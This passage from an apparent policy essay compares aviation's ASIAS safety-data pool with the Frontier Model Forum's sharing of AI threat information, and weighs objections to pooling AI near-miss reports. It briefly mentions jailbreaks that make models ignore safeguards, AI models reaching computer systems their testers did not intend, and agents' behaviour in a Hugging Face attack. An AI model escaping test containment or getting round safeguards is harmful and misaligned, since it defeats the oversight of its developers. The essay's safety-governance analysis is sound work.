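Companies may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or planning incident responses. Similarly, ASIAS members may use the pooled data only for safety. The Forum says its members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of "jailbreaks", which are ways of making a model ignore its safeguards (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*).

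The results are hard to judge from outside. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at the Forum's member companies but does not say what they were. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it. ASIAS is secretive too, but government auditors have examined it twice and published their findings.

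Regulators also take no part in the Forum's information sharing. Its mandate was to share information with government and civil society as well as among companies, but as of May 2026 only its members were taking part, and it was still exploring how to share with governments. If a member learned of a serious hazard this way, no regulator would be there to ask what the other members were doing about it.

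The Forum's members and the Code's signatories also overlap only partly. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign the Code. xAI signed the safety chapter and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code, but neither belongs to the Forum. All four companies that Virkkunen named are Forum members, so they had a private channel for warning each other about faulty test environments, but it is not publicly known whether they used it.

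### The objections to an ASIAS for AI

De-identification works poorly in a small group. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only five to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. With so few companies, rivals and the AI Office might be able to guess which one an anonymous report was about if it described an unusual product or test.

ASIAS started with 11 airlines, however, so a small membership does not by itself prevent a pool from working. The more serious difference is that several airlines fly the same type of aircraft, while AI companies mostly build their own models. A pool could make companies harder to identify by publishing less detail. It could also rely more on rules that bar members from punishing a company or using its information in marketing, which would give the company some protection even if other members learned its name.

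Companies also worry, with some reason, that a record of how a model failed could reveal trade secrets about how its developer trained it. But the Code already requires companies to describe each model's architecture and training method to the AI Office. A study of failed test environments would need less information, mainly what the barrier was, how the company thought it worked and why it didn't. The Forum's members have exchanged information about security weaknesses, so they evidently think some information of this kind is safe to share.

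Antitrust law gives companies more reason to share safety information carefully than to refuse to share it. Competitors who meet to discuss safety might reveal when they plan to release a model, or agree that none of them will adopt an expensive safeguard. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law, and its limits on what information companies share and how they use it help reduce these risks. A neutral custodian would help further, because companies would send it their records without seeing one another's. The Commission, which also enforces EU competition law, could say in advance which exchanges it regards as lawful.

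Another objection is that AI models change too quickly for shared hazard analysis. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a pattern found this year will probably matter next year, but a company may replace an AI model within months, before analysts have finished studying it. CAST took nearly three years to get from its first approach-and-landing meeting to a plan, which would be too slow for AI models.

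This objection is strong for weaknesses that belong to one model, such as a particular jailbreak, but much weaker for the equipment and procedures around the models. A test environment mistakenly connected to the internet is dangerous whichever model is inside, and probably more dangerous with the next one. A pool could begin with failures in equipment and procedures and leave the short-lived ones to the Forum's faster exchanges.

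Nobody has agreed on how to count near misses either. The Code's definition might cover thousands of harmless anomalies or almost nothing, depending on who applies it. The Forum warns that broad definitions would make useful reports hard to find among the rest, and that vague ones would make companies' figures impossible to compare. It wants specific thresholds, written with input from the companies that would have to report.

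Aviation has not completely solved this problem, as the conflicting counts of close encounters near Washington showed. But ASIAS produced useful studies by choosing one kind of event at a time. For AI, the first category could be any test in which a model reached a computer system that its testers had not meant it to reach. This category is narrow enough that events could be counted, and it would include cases in which no harm followed. Companies should help write the definition because they know how their tests work. Someone independent should make the final decision, since a company that dislikes reporting would benefit from a narrow definition.

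The Forum's other concern is that joining a sharing scheme might trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and that companies would then withhold information. Clearly separating sharing from reporting would address most of this concern. Companies would still report serious incidents to the AI Office within the Code's deadlines, and sharing an incident with the pool would neither replace that report nor require another.

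CAST's teams could use detailed crash reports to rank remedies, but AI companies have only a handful of documented incidents, so any ranking of theirs would rest largely on opinion. Pooling reports of near misses would be one way to gather evidence without waiting for more accidents.

The few incidents that have happened also need proper investigation. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent account of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Other companies can learn more from such an account than from a short disclosure by the company at fault. But no EU body has a standing duty to investigate AI incidents and publish their causes, as the NTSB does for aviation accidents in the US.
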